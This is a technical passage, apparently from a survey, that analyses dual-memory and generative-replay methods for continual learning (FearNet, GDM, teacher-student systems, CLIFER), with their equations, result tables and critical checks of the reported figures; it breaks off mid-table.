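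This reverses the imbalance in which the oldest classes dwindle with each copy. If the generator reproduces each task in proportion to its last training set, the first two tasks each make up 29% of the training data for the fifth task, and the fifth makes up 10%, which favours retention over learning. The dual system has less of this problem because each update of the large pair brings in several tasks at once, and the pair's age rises less with fewer updates.

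The generator also reconstructs the new examples, and the solver trains on these reconstructions. Because old and new images then come from the same VAE, it is harder for the solver to use artifacts left by the generator as evidence that an image belongs to an old class. This was a possible weakness of replay that mixed real and generated images.

### When the second memory helped

Kamra and colleagues compared the dual system with replay from a single generator-solver pair. The table gives average accuracy at the end of each sequence.

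| Task sequence | Two memories | One memory | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten MNIST digits, one per task | 81.8% | 59.6% | +22.2 |
| Six geometric shapes, one per task | 72.2% | 66.1% | +6.1 |
| Six versions of permuted MNIST | 83.1% | 86.1% | −3.0 |
| Eight Hindi consonants, one per task | 65.8% | 73.1% | −7.3 |

The dual system does better on two of the four sequences and worse on the other two. It is 4.5 points better on average across all four, but 1.4 points worse when the digits are excluded. Sequence length does not explain the pattern, because the second memory helped with six shapes and hurt with eight consonants. The losses may come from the extra copy from the small pair to the large pair, which does more harm when the small generators reproduce a task poorly.

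A longer test used 40 tasks, made from the ten digits and three sets of flipped or reflected versions. The dual system stayed more accurate than single-memory replay and took less time to train. Both results fit the argument for delaying consolidation, since the large pair trains only during sleep, while a single pair must retrain on all earlier tasks each time it learns a new one.

However, delay does not stop the copying errors. The long-term generator's samples of older digits were blurrier than those of recent ones, as expected of a VAE that has repeatedly learned from its own output.

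The task labels also make the comparison harder to interpret. In three of the four sequences, every task has a single class. A small pair that has learned only the digit 9 can output "9" for every image and always be right, because the label sends it only images of 9. If two of the ten digits were still in small pairs at the final test, they would add 20 points to the average accuracy whether or not the solver could recognise a digit. This is unlikely to explain the whole 22-point gap, since a single network would probably do well on the newest digits anyway. The dual system also scored lower in the comparison on Hindi consonants, despite having the same advantage.

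### FearNet's two memories

*FearNet* (Kemker and Kanan, 2017) avoids the extra copy by keeping real examples of recent classes until the next sleep phase. Its design is based on experiments in which mice learned to fear a place. As the memory aged, the amygdala, which regulates fear, switched from retrieving it through the hippocampus to retrieving it through the prefrontal cortex. FearNet's short-term store corresponds to the hippocampus, its long-term network to the prefrontal cortex, and the selector that chooses between them to the amygdala.

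FearNet's input is a list of numbers, called features, that a separate network computes from each image or sound. This network is trained beforehand on other data and then stays fixed. For images, it is ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet photographs, and it produces 2,048 numbers per image.

The short-term store keeps the features and label of every recent example. To classify an input x, it finds the nearest stored example of each class k and calculates

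βₖ = 1 / (ε + distance from x to the nearest example of class k)

P_short(k | x) = βₖ / (sum of β over all classes)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and βₖ is zero for classes with no stored examples. If the nearest cat is at distance 1, the nearest truck is at distance 3, and ε is negligible, then β is 1 for cat and ⅓ for truck, so the probabilities are 75% and 25%. This calculation requires no training, so the store can use a new class immediately.

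The long-term memory is an autoencoder whose encoder also feeds a classifier. An autoencoder is like a VAE without the noise and the penalty on the codes. It trains on

loss = classification error + Σⱼ λⱼ ‖hⱼ(encoder) − hⱼ(decoder)‖²

where hⱼ is the activity at layer j. The second part compares each encoder layer with the matching decoder layer. The weights λⱼ are 10,000 for the input layer, 1 for the next and 0.1 for the one after, so the network concentrates on reproducing the input itself. The decoder learns at a hundredth of the encoder's rate, because it has to keep producing the old classes.

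FearNet stores the mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c of each class's codes, because nothing keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. The covariance matrix describes how the numbers in a code vary together. To generate an example of class c, FearNet draws a code from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance and passes it through the decoder. The example's class is already known, so the old solver doesn't have to label it.

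FearNet usually sleeps after every ten new classes. For each old class, it generates as many examples as the store holds, on average, for each recent class. It trains the long-term network on these and the real recent examples for 60 passes, then updates the means and covariances and empties the store. Every class has equal weight, but the computation grows with the number of classes. With 500 examples per class, in the first sleep after learning 50 classes, FearNet generates 25,000 examples and uses 5,000 real ones. Four sleeps later, it generates 45,000.

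### Choosing a memory at test time

Kamra and colleagues also tested a version of their system without task labels. A VAE reconstructs images better when they resemble those it was trained on, so this version uses reconstruction error to identify which memory holds a task. If a memory's error on the task is below 1.55, the system treats that memory as the one that holds it. This version's accuracy was 76.6%.

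This version measures the error over all of a task's samples together, which averages out the oddities of individual images. It therefore still depends on being given images already grouped by task, so it can't be used on a single photograph.

FearNet has to choose for each input separately. It cannot simply take the more confident memory. Just after a sleep phase, the short-term store holds one class and gives that class a probability of 100% for any input. Kemker and Kanan therefore trained a third network, the selector, on the stored recent examples and generated old ones. Its output A is between 0 and 1. FearNet combines it with the short-term store's highest probability:

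ψ = [A / (1 − A)] · max P_short(k | x)

If ψ is greater than the long-term network's highest probability, FearNet uses the short-term store. Otherwise it uses the long-term network.

The paper's description of A contradicts this formula. According to the paper, A = 1 means the long-term network should be used, but as A approaches 1, ψ grows without limit and the formula always selects the short-term store. The formula appears in the same form in the paper's pseudocode, and it agrees with another sentence that describes ψ as weighted by confidence that the memory is in the short-term store. It is therefore almost certain that the description of A is a mistake and that A is the estimated probability that the input belongs to a recent class.

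On this reading, A/(1 − A) is the odds that the class is recent. Suppose the short-term store's top probability is 0.9 and the long-term network's is 0.6. With A = 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1 and ψ is 3.6, which is above 0.6, so the short-term store supplies the answer. With A = 0.2, the odds are 1 to 4 and ψ is 0.225, which is below 0.6, so the long-term network supplies it. When the store holds only one class, its probability is always 1, so its answer is always used if A exceeds one half.

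Kemker and Kanan measured how much the selector's mistakes reduced accuracy by comparing the selector with an oracle that always chose the memory that held the class. They tested both on CIFAR-100, on CUB-200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, and on 100 classes from AudioSet, a collection of ten-second sound clips. The table shows the average accuracy on each class just after FearNet learned it.

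| Data | With the oracle | With the selector | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.2% | 82.4% | 8.8 |
| CUB-200 | 72.9% | 59.8% | 13.1 |
| AudioSet | 70.1% | 45.5% | 24.6 |

The selector thus often sent a new sound to a network that had never learned it, so the model could not use its memory of that sound. The initial classes suffered less, scoring 3.8 points below joint training on CIFAR-100, 4.4 on CUB-200 and 0.8 on AudioSet.

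Kemker and Kanan also tried three simpler selectors, all standard outlier detection methods, which judge whether an input fits the data in the short-term store. These did much worse, scoring 0.37, 0.54 and 0.70 compared with 0.95 for the trained selector, on an overall measure where 1 means parity with joint training. Two were biased towards the short-term store and the third towards the long-term network. The trained selector probably did better partly because it trains on generated examples of old classes as well as real examples of recent ones.

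### FearNet's results

In the main experiments, FearNet first learned half of the classes together and then the rest one at a time. It needed no task labels at test time. Kemker and Kanan gave all methods the same features. They divided each method's accuracy on all classes seen so far by that of a jointly trained network, then averaged this ratio over the learning sessions.

| Method | Old data it keeps | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | AudioSet |
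|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | All examples | 0.879 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| GeppNet | All examples | 0.754 | 0.645 | 0.879 |
| Fixed expansion layer | None | 0.619 | 0.641 | 0.456 |
| iCaRL | 20 examples per class | 0.749 | 0.864 | 0.733 |
| FearNet | Class means and covariances | 0.947 | 0.891 | 0.932 |

GeppNet, an earlier system, arranges its inputs on a two-dimensional map and retrains on old data. The fixed expansion layer is a large, sparse layer that never changes and reduces overlap between representations. iCaRL retrains on a few stored examples and assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

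FearNet had the best overall score on all three data sets, by a wide margin on CIFAR-100 and a narrow one on the bird data set, CUB-200. Letting iCaRL store up to 100 examples per class raised its scores to 0.822, 0.882 and 0.771, still below FearNet's. CUB-200 has only about 30 training images per species, so iCaRL stored all of them.

The paper also says that FearNet retained the initial classes best on all three data sets, but in its figures for the birds, iCaRL scored 0.942 and FearNet 0.924. Other models were better at learning new classes. The fixed expansion layer reached almost 100% on each new class but forgot the old ones. On AudioSet, both iCaRL and GeppNet were slightly better than FearNet at recognising the newest class.

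The formula behind FearNet's score of 0.947 divides accuracy at every session by the same figure, which for CIFAR-100 is the 69.9% that joint training reached on all 100 classes. The early sessions involve only a little over 50 classes, which are easier to tell apart, so the score does not mean that FearNet finished within about 5% of joint training. These easier sessions may be why the oracle version scored 1.002, slightly better than joint training, though Kemker and Kanan point out that better regularisation could also produce scores above 1.

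Several other aspects of the test made retention easier. Half of the classes arrived together, so the network had learned a good encoding before the first new class arrived. The remaining 50 classes required only about five sleep phases on CIFAR-100 and AudioSet, and those on CUB-200 about ten. The frozen features mattered more, because the layers that produced them could not forget and had already been trained on ImageNet to distinguish many kinds of object. The experiments therefore tested whether a small network can remember how to classify good features, which is much easier than learning the features themselves from a sequence of tasks. Kemker and Kanan list learning features from raw inputs as future work.

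### How often to sleep and what to store

FearNet allows a fairly direct test of delayed consolidation, because researchers can change how often it sleeps without changing the rest of the system. Kemker and Kanan varied the interval between sleeps from 1 to 15 classes on CUB-200. With longer intervals, FearNet retained its initial classes better, as the copy-count argument predicts, since each sleep disturbs the long-term weights. But it recognised new classes less well. The short-term store held more classes to confuse with one another, and its nearest-neighbour matching generalises less well than a trained network. The best interval therefore depends on the quality of the short-term store as well as the number of copies.

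Sleeping after every class is also the closest the experiments come to a single-memory version of FearNet. The other comparisons are with different methods, so they cannot separate the benefit of having two memories from the benefit of FearNet's way of generating old examples.

The covariance matrices were important to those generated examples. When Kemker and Kanan stored only the variance of each number in the code, and not how the numbers vary together, the overall score on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.959 to 0.800, and retention of the initial classes fell from 0.942 to 0.781. If two numbers normally rise and fall together, drawing them independently often makes one high and the other low. The decoder was not trained on such codes and may turn them into examples unlike any member of the class. The full-covariance score here is 0.012 above the one in the main comparison, so differences of about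 0.01 between methods may not mean much.

FearNet also performed better on CUB-200 as the number of initial classes rose from 10 to 150, because it had more data from which to learn its code and went through fewer sleep phases afterward. In another experiment, a single FearNet network learned 200 classes of pictures and sounds. Starting with the pictures, from CIFAR-100, and adding the sounds gave an overall score of 0.854. Starting with the sounds, which the network learned less well, and adding the pictures gave only 0.634. Starting with a mixture of both gave 0.820.

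### FearNet's memory costs

Kemker and Kanan list the storage that each method needs for CIFAR-100, along with an estimate for 1,000 classes.

| Method | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| FearNet | 10.7 MB | 74.4 MB |
| iCaRL | 17.6 MB | 166.0 MB |
| Fixed expansion layer | 272.5 MB | 395.0 MB |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.1 GB | 40.9 GB |

FearNet's 10.7 MB covers the networks' weights and the class statistics. Each class has a covariance matrix for its 130-number code, and the matrix's 16,900 entries take about 68 kB at four bytes each. The matrices for 100 classes therefore take 6.8 MB, which is most of the total and is consistent with the drop to 3.8 MB when FearNet stores only variances.

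This figure excludes the real examples stored until the next sleep. Ten classes with 500 examples each, at 2,048 numbers per example, occupy about 41 MB. FearNet therefore needs around 52 MB at its peak for CIFAR-100, while iCaRL needs about 22 MB, including the current class's data. With 1,000 classes, FearNet would again need less memory than iCaRL, about 115 MB compared with 170 MB, because its temporary store does not grow with the number of classes already learned. On CUB-200, which has about 30 examples per class, the temporary store takes only 2.5 MB.

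The nearest-neighbour figure appears to be ten times too high. The features of all 50,000 training images would take 0.41 GB at four bytes per number, the size consistent with the rows for iCaRL and FearNet.

FearNet keeps every example of up to ten classes until it consolidates them, so the abstract's claim that it does not store previous examples is true only of consolidated classes. This may be acceptable on a device with limited long-term storage, but not where a privacy rule requires deleting the data as soon as the task ends. Kamra and colleagues' system would comply with such a rule because its short-term memory, like its long-term memory, is generative.

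### Teachers and students

Other systems train a student model to reproduce what a teacher model can generate. If the student learns both old and new data, the system doesn't need to select a memory at test time.

In an early version, *Lifelong Generative Modeling* (2017), the teacher and student are both VAEs. The teacher generates old data, and the student trains on these samples together with the new data, while an extra loss term keeps its codes for the old data consistent with the teacher's. When the next task arrives, the student replaces the teacher, and a new student starts from a copy of its weights. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model from before the latest task, like the final-storage network in French's pseudo-recurrent model. This is ordinary generative replay, with a new copy of the model made for every task.

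*Lifelong Teacher-Student Network Learning* (Ye and Bors, 2021) uses a GAN as the teacher because a VAE's blurred images make poor replay material. The student is still a VAE because a GAN has no encoder to turn an image into a code. The teacher trains on equal parts real new data and its own samples of old data, while the student trains on the new data and the teacher's samples. The student can start from the teacher's latest samples, but the teacher must still relearn all the old data from its own samples for every new data set.

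Using a GAN as the teacher made little difference when the model learned two data sets in sequence. After training on MNIST and then SVHN, accuracy on MNIST was 96.66% with the GAN teacher and 96.59% for *Lifelong Generative Modeling*. The difference was larger when a third data set was added.

| Data set, in order of learning | GAN teacher, VAE student | *Lifelong Generative Modeling* | MemoryGANs |
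|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.83% | 94.53% | 94.58% |
| SVHN | 67.93% | 31.23% | 66.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.03% | 64.08% | 58.62% |

With a VAE as teacher, the system lost more than half of its accuracy on house numbers after training on CIFAR-10. With a GAN as teacher, it kept most of that accuracy, though the student learned CIFAR-10 less well. Ye and Bors report the highest average accuracy for their system, 72.60% against 61.34% for MemoryGANs, a rival method that also replays GAN samples. But the three MemoryGANs figures average 73.3%, which puts that method slightly ahead. The experiment is therefore good evidence for replaying GAN samples, but not for adding a student.

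### Freezing a generator for each part of the stream

A long-term memory can avoid recopying altogether if it adds a new generator for new material and never changes the old ones. *Lifelong knowledge distillation* describes such a teacher, a mixture of GANs that grows with the complexity of the tasks. The method requires known task boundaries.

Ye and Bors (2025) removed that requirement in *Task-Free Continual Generative Modelling Via Dynamic Teacher-Student Framework*. The system develops an idea from their *Continual Variational Autoencoder via Continual Generative Knowledge Distillation*. Its short-term memory is a buffer of up to 5,000 recent real images, and its long-term memory is a teacher made of several generators, called experts.

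1. Each small batch of new images enters the buffer. If the buffer is full, the oldest images leave.
2. The newest expert trains on the buffer. The earlier experts stay frozen.
3. When the buffer is full, the system measures the Fréchet Inception distance between the buffer and samples from each frozen expert.
4. If even the closest frozen expert is further away than a set threshold, the buffer contains something new. The system freezes the newest expert, adds another and empties the buffer.
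5. A VAE student trains on the buffer and on samples from all the frozen experts.

Each expert learns only from real images, never from another generator's output, so its errors do not build up over the sequence. The student learns old data only from the experts' samples, which are one copy away from the originals, however long ago the system saw them. However, the teacher keeps growing. To limit this growth, the system looks for pairs of experts whose samples the student encodes similarly, and deletes the expert in each pair that differs less from the remaining experts.

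Ye and Bors tested the student on a stream of six data sets: MNIST, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST, Fashion-MNIST with inverted brightness, MNIST rotated by 180 degrees, and CIFAR-10. In a harder version, each data set arrived in five parts with two classes each. The table gives the average Fréchet Inception distance of the resulting images, where lower is better.

| System | Long-term memory | Whole data sets | Two classes at a time |
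|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 194.0 | 195.6 |
| Random stored examples | Buffer of real images | 154.2 | 161.3 |
| *Lifelong Generative Modeling* | One VAE | 131.3 | 130.9 |
| 2021 teacher-student system | One GAN | 67.7 | 112.8 |
| CN-DPM | 18 frozen VAEs | 104.8 | 88.4 |
| 2025 system, VAEs | 11 experts | 102.6 | 97.5 |
| 2025 system, GANs | 16 or 11 experts | 49.0 | 47.2 |
| 2025 system, GANs, pruned | 7 experts | 43.1 | 52.1 |
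| 2025 system, diffusion models | 7 experts | 42.0 | – |

CN-DPM, an earlier system, also combines a short-term buffer with frozen VAEs but uses a different rule for adding them. With VAEs as experts, the 2025 system did about as well as CN-DPM, so the new rule by itself did little to improve image quality, though it reduced the number of experts needed. On whole data sets, a single GAN repeatedly retrained on its own samples of earlier data beat every collection of frozen VAEs, so the quality of the generator mattered more there than avoiding repeated copying.

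The ranking changed when the classes arrived two at a time, in 30 parts instead of six. The single GAN's score worsened from 67.7 to 112.8, falling behind the frozen VAEs, while the frozen GANs' score stayed about the same. One would expect this if copying errors build up with the number of updates. The single GAN also did much worse when Ye and Bors changed the order of the data sets, with averages of 112.6 and 128.8, compared with 57.3 and 47.0 for the frozen GANs.

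The frozen experts have drawbacks that don't appear in the average results. Frequently checking for new material and comparing experts both take a lot of computation. Diffusion models are too slow to generate samples for each check, so every diffusion expert keeps a few real images, which the system compares with the buffer instead. These images are stored permanently, which weakens the claim that the long-term memory needs no old data.

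To classify images, Ye and Bors attached a classifier to each VAE expert and left out the student. The system chooses between these memories by calculating how probable the image is under each VAE, then uses the classifier attached to the VAE with the highest probability. When the data arrived as a stream without task labels, it reached an accuracy of 95.78% on split MNIST, 53.98% on split CIFAR-10 and 26.92% on split CIFAR-100. Replay of randomly stored examples reached 92.16%, 42.48% and 19.57%, respectively. The improvements are clear, but accuracy on the 100 classes of split CIFAR-100 is still low.

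Starting from a large pre-trained image network raised accuracy much further and left less room for the memory system to improve it. With task boundaries given during training, the system scored 77.92% on ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects), 91.02% on CUB-200 (birds) and 80.12% on car models. RanPAC, the best of the other methods on all three, scored 77.90%, 90.30% and 77.50%.

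*Online Task Free Continual Learning via Dynamic Expansionable Memory Distribution* (2025) also trains generative models without task labels, using one memory for changing information and an expandable one to protect essential long-term knowledge. In *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay*, García-Santaclara, Fernández-Castro and colleagues (2026) use prototypes instead of a neural generator for tables of numerical data. Their system stores these typical data points, adjusts them as new data arrive, and generates replay samples from them. It forgot less than replay of stored examples on most of the data sets they tested. Prototypes are far easier to maintain for short rows of measurements than for photographs, because averaging photographs pixel by pixel usually produces a blur.

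## Separate memories for object instances and object categories

In the dual-memory systems of Kamra and colleagues and of Kemker and Kanan, each task starts in the fast memory and later moves to the slow one. In the growing dual-memory network (GDM), the two memories instead learn at different levels of detail. The episodic memory learns to recognise individual objects, such as one particular cup, and the semantic memory learns categories, such as cups. The episodic memory keeps what it learned about an object after the semantic memory has learned the category.

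Parisi, Tani and colleagues (2018), in *Lifelong Learning of Spatiotemporal Representations with Dual-Memory Recurrent Self-Organization*, designed GDM to learn from video. They tested it on a benchmark that Lomonaco and Maltoni introduced in *CORe50* (2017). The benchmark contains 50 household objects, five in each of ten categories, filmed in 11 sessions with different backgrounds and lighting. Each clip lasts about 15 seconds and shows a person turning an object in front of the camera. A model can be tested on identifying either the individual object or its category.

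VGG, a pre-trained image network, converts each video frame into 256 features. It stays fixed while GDM learns, and both memories work with these features instead of images.

### How the episodic memory grows

The episodic memory is a collection of units that starts with two and adds more as it needs them. Each unit j stores a weight vector w_j, which represents the features of a typical frame, and two context vectors, which represent what came before that frame. For a new frame with features x, the network calculates each unit's distance:

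d_j = 0.67‖x − w_j‖² + 0.24‖C₁ − c_j,1‖² + 0.09‖C₂ − c_j,2‖²

The unit with the smallest distance, b, is the best match. C₁ and C₂ are the current context, which the network builds from the best match for the previous frame:

C_k(t) = 0.7·w_b(t − 1) + 0.3·c_b,k−1(t − 1)

Two frames that look alike can therefore match different units if different views led up to them. The network's activity measures how well the best match fits, and equals 1 for a perfect fit:

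a = exp(−d_b)

Each unit also has a habituation counter h, which starts at 1 and falls whenever the unit is the best match:

Δh = τ·κ·(1 − h) − τ

With the paper's settings, τ = 0.3 and κ = 1.05, h drops to 0.70 after one match, 0.35 after three and 0.09 after eight, then levels off near 0.05. The counter controls how far the unit moves towards the new frame:

Δw = ε·h·(x − w)

The learning rate ε is 0.5 for the best match. The network also links the best match to the second-best one. Units linked to the best match move too, with a learning rate of 0.005. The context vectors move towards C₁ and C₂ by the same rule.

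The network adds a unit only if the activity is below 0.3 and the best match has a habituation counter below 0.1. The first condition means that the distance is above 1.20, since −ln 0.3 = 1.20. The second means that the best match must already be well trained. Three invented cases show how the conditions combine.

| Distance | Activity | Earlier matches of the unit | Habituation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
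| 1.0 | 0.37 | 8 | 0.09 | The unit moves 5% of the way to the frame |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 3 | 0.35 | The unit moves 18% of the way to the frame |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 8 | 0.09 | The network adds a unit halfway between the two |

This limits forgetting even without replay. A new object changes only the best-matching unit and its neighbours, and the best-matching unit hardly moves if it is already well trained. If the new object looks unfamiliar, it gets units of its own. The remaining risk is that frames of a new object match an old object's units and gradually pull them away from the old object.

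Each unit counts how often it was the best match for each label and predicts the label with the highest count. The labels don't affect when the episodic memory adds or moves units, so this part of the learning is unsupervised.

### How the semantic memory uses labels

The semantic memory is a second growing network with the same equations. Its input is the weight vector of the episodic unit that best matched the current frame. It also uses category labels to decide when to change, through two extra rules:

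- It adds a unit only if the best match predicts the wrong category.
- It moves the best match only if that unit predicts the right category.

Suppose the best-matching unit in the semantic memory predicts "cup". If the object is a cup the system has never seen, the unit moves slightly towards it, so one unit can come to cover several cups. If the object is a can, the unit doesn't move, so learning about cans cannot shift the representation of cups. The network then adds a unit for the can if the other two conditions also hold. The activity threshold is 0.001, so the distance must be above 6.9 to meet the activity condition.

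A can that lies closer than this to a well-trained cup unit changes no weights. It only adds to that unit's count for "can". If this happens often enough, the unit's prediction will switch from "cup" to "can", so the rules protect the positions of old units better than their labels.

Each episodic unit responds to a window of three frames. Each semantic unit responds to three successive episodic matches, which together cover five frames, or one second of video. The design is based on complementary learning systems theory, in which the neocortex also encodes longer stretches of experience than the hippocampus.

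### Replay along temporal links

The episodic memory also records the order in which its units become active. Whenever unit j is the best match immediately after unit i, the link P(i, j) increases by 1. To generate replay, the network starts from a unit and repeatedly follows the strongest link. If unit 9 has followed unit 4 twelve times and unit 2 has followed unit 4 three times, a sequence that reaches unit 4 continues with unit 9. The network ignores links from a unit to itself, so the sequence moves on even if one unit matched many frames in a row.

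The network generates one short sequence from each episodic unit, with labels taken from the units' counts, and trains both memories on these sequences after each pass through a batch of new data. It needs no stored video. (The paper's formula for the replayed sequences actually selects the unit that most often came before, which would play them backwards. An earlier formula and the description both refer to the next unit.)

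Parisi and colleagues describe this as pseudo-rehearsal, since the network replays artificial inputs that it labels itself. These inputs are the units' own weight vectors, which are running averages of real features, so they resemble stored prototypes more than samples from a VAE or GAN. A VAE can keep generating new variations of a cup, whereas GDM replays the same few views until its units change. However, GDM keeps its old units in place, so it avoids the copying errors a generator makes when it has to relearn old data from its own samples.

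In the semantic memory, replay can correct mistakes directly. If a replayed cup now matches a unit labelled "can", the network can add a unit for it. Replay's benefit to the episodic memory is less obvious. When a replayed pattern matches the unit it came from, x equals w, so the weight update is zero. But the match still lowers the unit's habituation counter, so later objects move the unit less. It also adds to the label count and renews the unit's connections, which the network might otherwise remove because of their age. The experiments did not separate these effects.

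### Results on CORe50

Parisi and colleagues trained the system on eight of the filming sessions and tested it on the other three, which showed the same objects in new surroundings. In the main experiment, the system learned the ten categories one at a time and trained on each only once. The table compares these results with those from training on all the data together for 35 passes.

| Training | Instance accuracy | Category accuracy |
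|---|---|---|
| All data together | 79.43% | 93.92% |
| One category at a time, no replay | 75.93% | 85.53% |
| One category at a time, with replay | 82.14% | 91.18% |

Replay raised instance accuracy by 6.2 points and category accuracy by 5.7. It helped more with the category the system had learned first, raising instance accuracy on that category's five objects from 69.25% to 80.41% and category accuracy from 79.53% to 89.21%. This is what one would expect if replay reduces forgetting, since the system has had the most time to forget the first category.

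Without replay, learning in sequence lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on instances and 8.4 points on categories, so the semantic memory was affected more. With replay, instance accuracy was higher than after joint training on all the data, so joint training was not an upper limit for this system.

They also ran the benchmark's three standard scenarios. Later batches bring known objects in new conditions, new objects, or a mixture of both.

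| Method | New conditions | New objects | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDM with replay | 87.94% | 86.14% | 87.06% |
| GDM without replay | 74.87% | 73.02% | 72.57% |
| Image network trained on all data so far | 65.15% | 64.65% | 64.13% |
| EWC | 57.40% | 26.22% | 28.31% |
| No protection | 54.69% | 10.75% | 19.39% |

Replay added 13 to 14 points in every scenario. But even without replay, GDM was 8 to 10 points ahead of an image network that kept all its earlier data and retrained on it. Less forgetting cannot explain that lead, because the image network had access to all the data.

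Temporal context probably explains much of GDM's advantage over the image network. The image network classified single frames, while GDM could also use the preceding frames. When Parisi and colleagues trained GDM on all the data together but removed the context vectors, instance accuracy fell from 79.43% to 70.42%, close to the image network's 69.08%. Category accuracy fell from 93.92% to 83.54%, against 80.23% for the image network. They acknowledge that context gave their system a clear advantage.

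Part of GDM's lead may come from the scoring. If its scores are for ten categories and the others are for 50 objects, GDM had the easier test. Its 86–88% is between the 79.43% it reached on instances and the 93.92% it reached on categories after training on everything together. The image network's 64–65% is just below its 69.08% on instances. The paper does not make clear what was scored, because it defines classes as categories in one scenario, but in another the batches add up to 50 objects. This should not affect the comparison of GDM with and without replay.

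### A feature extractor that had seen the objects

Like FearNet, GDM benefits from frozen features, and it may benefit more. *Learning Then, Learning Now, and Every Second in Between* (Logacjov, Kerzel and Wermter, 2021), a study from the same Hamburg research group, reports that the feature extractor had been fine-tuned on all 50 objects in CORe50. The extractor had therefore already learned to represent objects that GDM was supposed to encounter for the first time later.

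Logacjov and colleagues tested how much this matters with a new set of 100 virtual objects in ten categories, which a simulated robot turns in its hand. They trained the feature extractor on three objects from each category, trained GDM on five others, and tested on the remaining two. They compared GDM with A-SOINN+, a single growing network they built that uses GDM's label counts and the two rules of its semantic memory, but has no second memory or replay. A second version of A-SOINN+ omits the rule that new units can be added only for misclassified inputs. The table gives category accuracy, averaged over tests made after each of the ten categories was learned.

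| Test | GDM with replay | A-SOINN+ | A-SOINN+ without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORe50 | 99.19% | 97.26% | 99.33% |
| New objects, plain backgrounds | 92.60% | 93.07% | 95.71% |
| New objects, simple real backgrounds | 89.86% | 90.70% | 90.06% |
| New objects, complex real backgrounds | 84.88% | 88.51% | 88.28% |
| New objects, cluttered artificial backgrounds | 80.69% | 81.07% | 86.93% |

With an extractor fine-tuned on CORe50, all three systems named the CORe50 categories almost perfectly, so the benchmark was of little use for comparing them. Accuracy was lower on the new data set, but the drop can't be attributed only to the loss of the extractor's advantage, because the test objects were also new to the growing networks. The extractor had already trained on every category, even those in the new data set, so these experiments test the learning of new objects more strictly than the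 learning of new categories.

A single network without replay matched GDM on every test, so high category accuracy requires neither two memories nor replay when the fixed features are good. The results also don't show that the semantic memory is necessary. The episodic units store category labels too, so they could be used to predict the category without it, but Parisi and colleagues did not compare GDM with that simpler system.

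Replay may still make learning more stable. A-SOINN+ forgot more than GDM, and its accuracy depended more on the order of the categories. Its accuracy often dropped when it learned pocket watches and presents, because it added many units for these varied categories and some of the new units were close to units for older categories. GDM did not have this problem, and neither did the version of A-SOINN+ that could add units freely. Logacjov and colleagues recommend adding pseudo-rehearsal to their system.

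GDM's size is another limit. The network removes connections that go unused for too long, then deletes units with no connections left. Parisi and colleagues did not study this deletion, but suggested that replay could protect useful units from it. In Logacjov and colleagues' tests, replay did not fully make up for aggressive deletion. When the age limit for connections was 6,000 steps, GDM scored 73.95% on plain backgrounds, compared with 92.60% when the limit was 28,000.

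The larger version kept about 6,000 units in most tests. On the most cluttered backgrounds, it took 28 hours to train and filled 649 MB, while A-SOINN+ took four minutes and 0.7 MB. Training slows down as the memory grows because the network compares every frame with every unit, and replay adds a sequence for each unit. The file size grows faster than the number of units. Going from about 2,800 units to 6,000 made the file 4.4 times as large, roughly as expected if it consists mostly of tables of links between pairs of units.

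### When replay helps only one level

Parisi and colleagues found that replay helped instances and categories about equally. *Lifelong 3D Object Recognition and Grasp Synthesis* (Santhakumar and Kasaei, 2021) reports a different result with a version of GDM for a robot that recognises objects and picks them up. The experiments used 50 simulated objects in ten categories, viewed with a depth camera, and again introduced one category at a time.

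| | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Instance accuracy | 60.0% | 57.3% |
| Category accuracy | 56.8% | 73.8% |
| Size of episodic memory | 6.8 MB | 14.9 MB |
| Size of semantic memory | 3.5 MB | 18.7 MB |

Replay raised category accuracy by 17 points and lowered instance accuracy by nearly three. The semantic memory also became more than five times as large and ended up bigger than the episodic memory, although it is meant to be the compact one. Santhakumar and Kasaei attribute this to noise they added to the data, which sometimes changed an object's shape completely. This could happen because of the growth rule, which lets the semantic memory add a unit whenever it misclassifies a replayed pattern. Replay then corrects its errors but makes it larger. The episodic memory has no such rule, which may be why replay did not help it here.

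Without replay, category accuracy was lower than instance accuracy. Looking up the category of each object the system named would have given the right category at least 60% of the time, so the semantic memory did worse than a simple lookup table.

Replay also helped more when new categories arrived than when the system met new examples of known ones. In three scenarios modelled on those of CORe50, it added 17.4 points for new categories, 5.6 for new instances of known categories and 6.6 for a mixture. (The figures that the paper gives for other methods are no guide to which method is best, since they are identical to the published ones for CORe50, a different data set.)

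Santhakumar and Kasaei changed the rule for deleting units so that well-trained units would survive even after long inactivity. This helped both memories, but each had a different best setting. The setting with the highest instance accuracy kept more units than the one they chose, and scored 2.3 points higher on instances but 4.1 points lower on categories. Fine detail helps to distinguish two cups, but it can make it harder to recognize that both are cups.

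### CLIFER and imagined facial expressions

GDM can replay only what it has already seen. *CLIFER* (Churamani and Gunes, 2020) adds a generator that can also produce examples of classes the learner has not yet seen. The system learns how one particular person expresses anger, happiness, fear, sadness, surprise and a neutral state, with the expressions arriving one at a time.

The generator is a conditional adversarial autoencoder. Its encoder turns a photograph of a face into a code, and its decoder combines the code with an expression label to produce a new image. Discriminators, as in a GAN, push the images to look realistic. Learning a new expression then works as follows:

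1. The encoder converts the person's photographs into codes, and the episodic memory learns from them.
2. The semantic memory learns from the episodic units that matched, together with the expression labels.
3. The generator takes the episodic units and produces the same person's face with each of the six expressions.
4. The encoder converts these images into codes again, and both memories train on them.

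After seeing only a person's neutral face, the system can train on a generated image of that person looking angry. The generator can produce this image only if it has already learned from other faces what anger looks like. An "unseen" expression is new only for that person, so the method adapts general knowledge to an individual and does not discover new categories.

Churamani and Gunes tested CLIFER on 24 people from RAVDESS and ten from MMI, two collections of posed expressions, and on nine people from BAUM-1, a collection of spontaneous ones. They trained a separate model for each person. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of a class's examples that the system finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right.

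| Data set | Episodic memory | Semantic memory |
|---|---|---|
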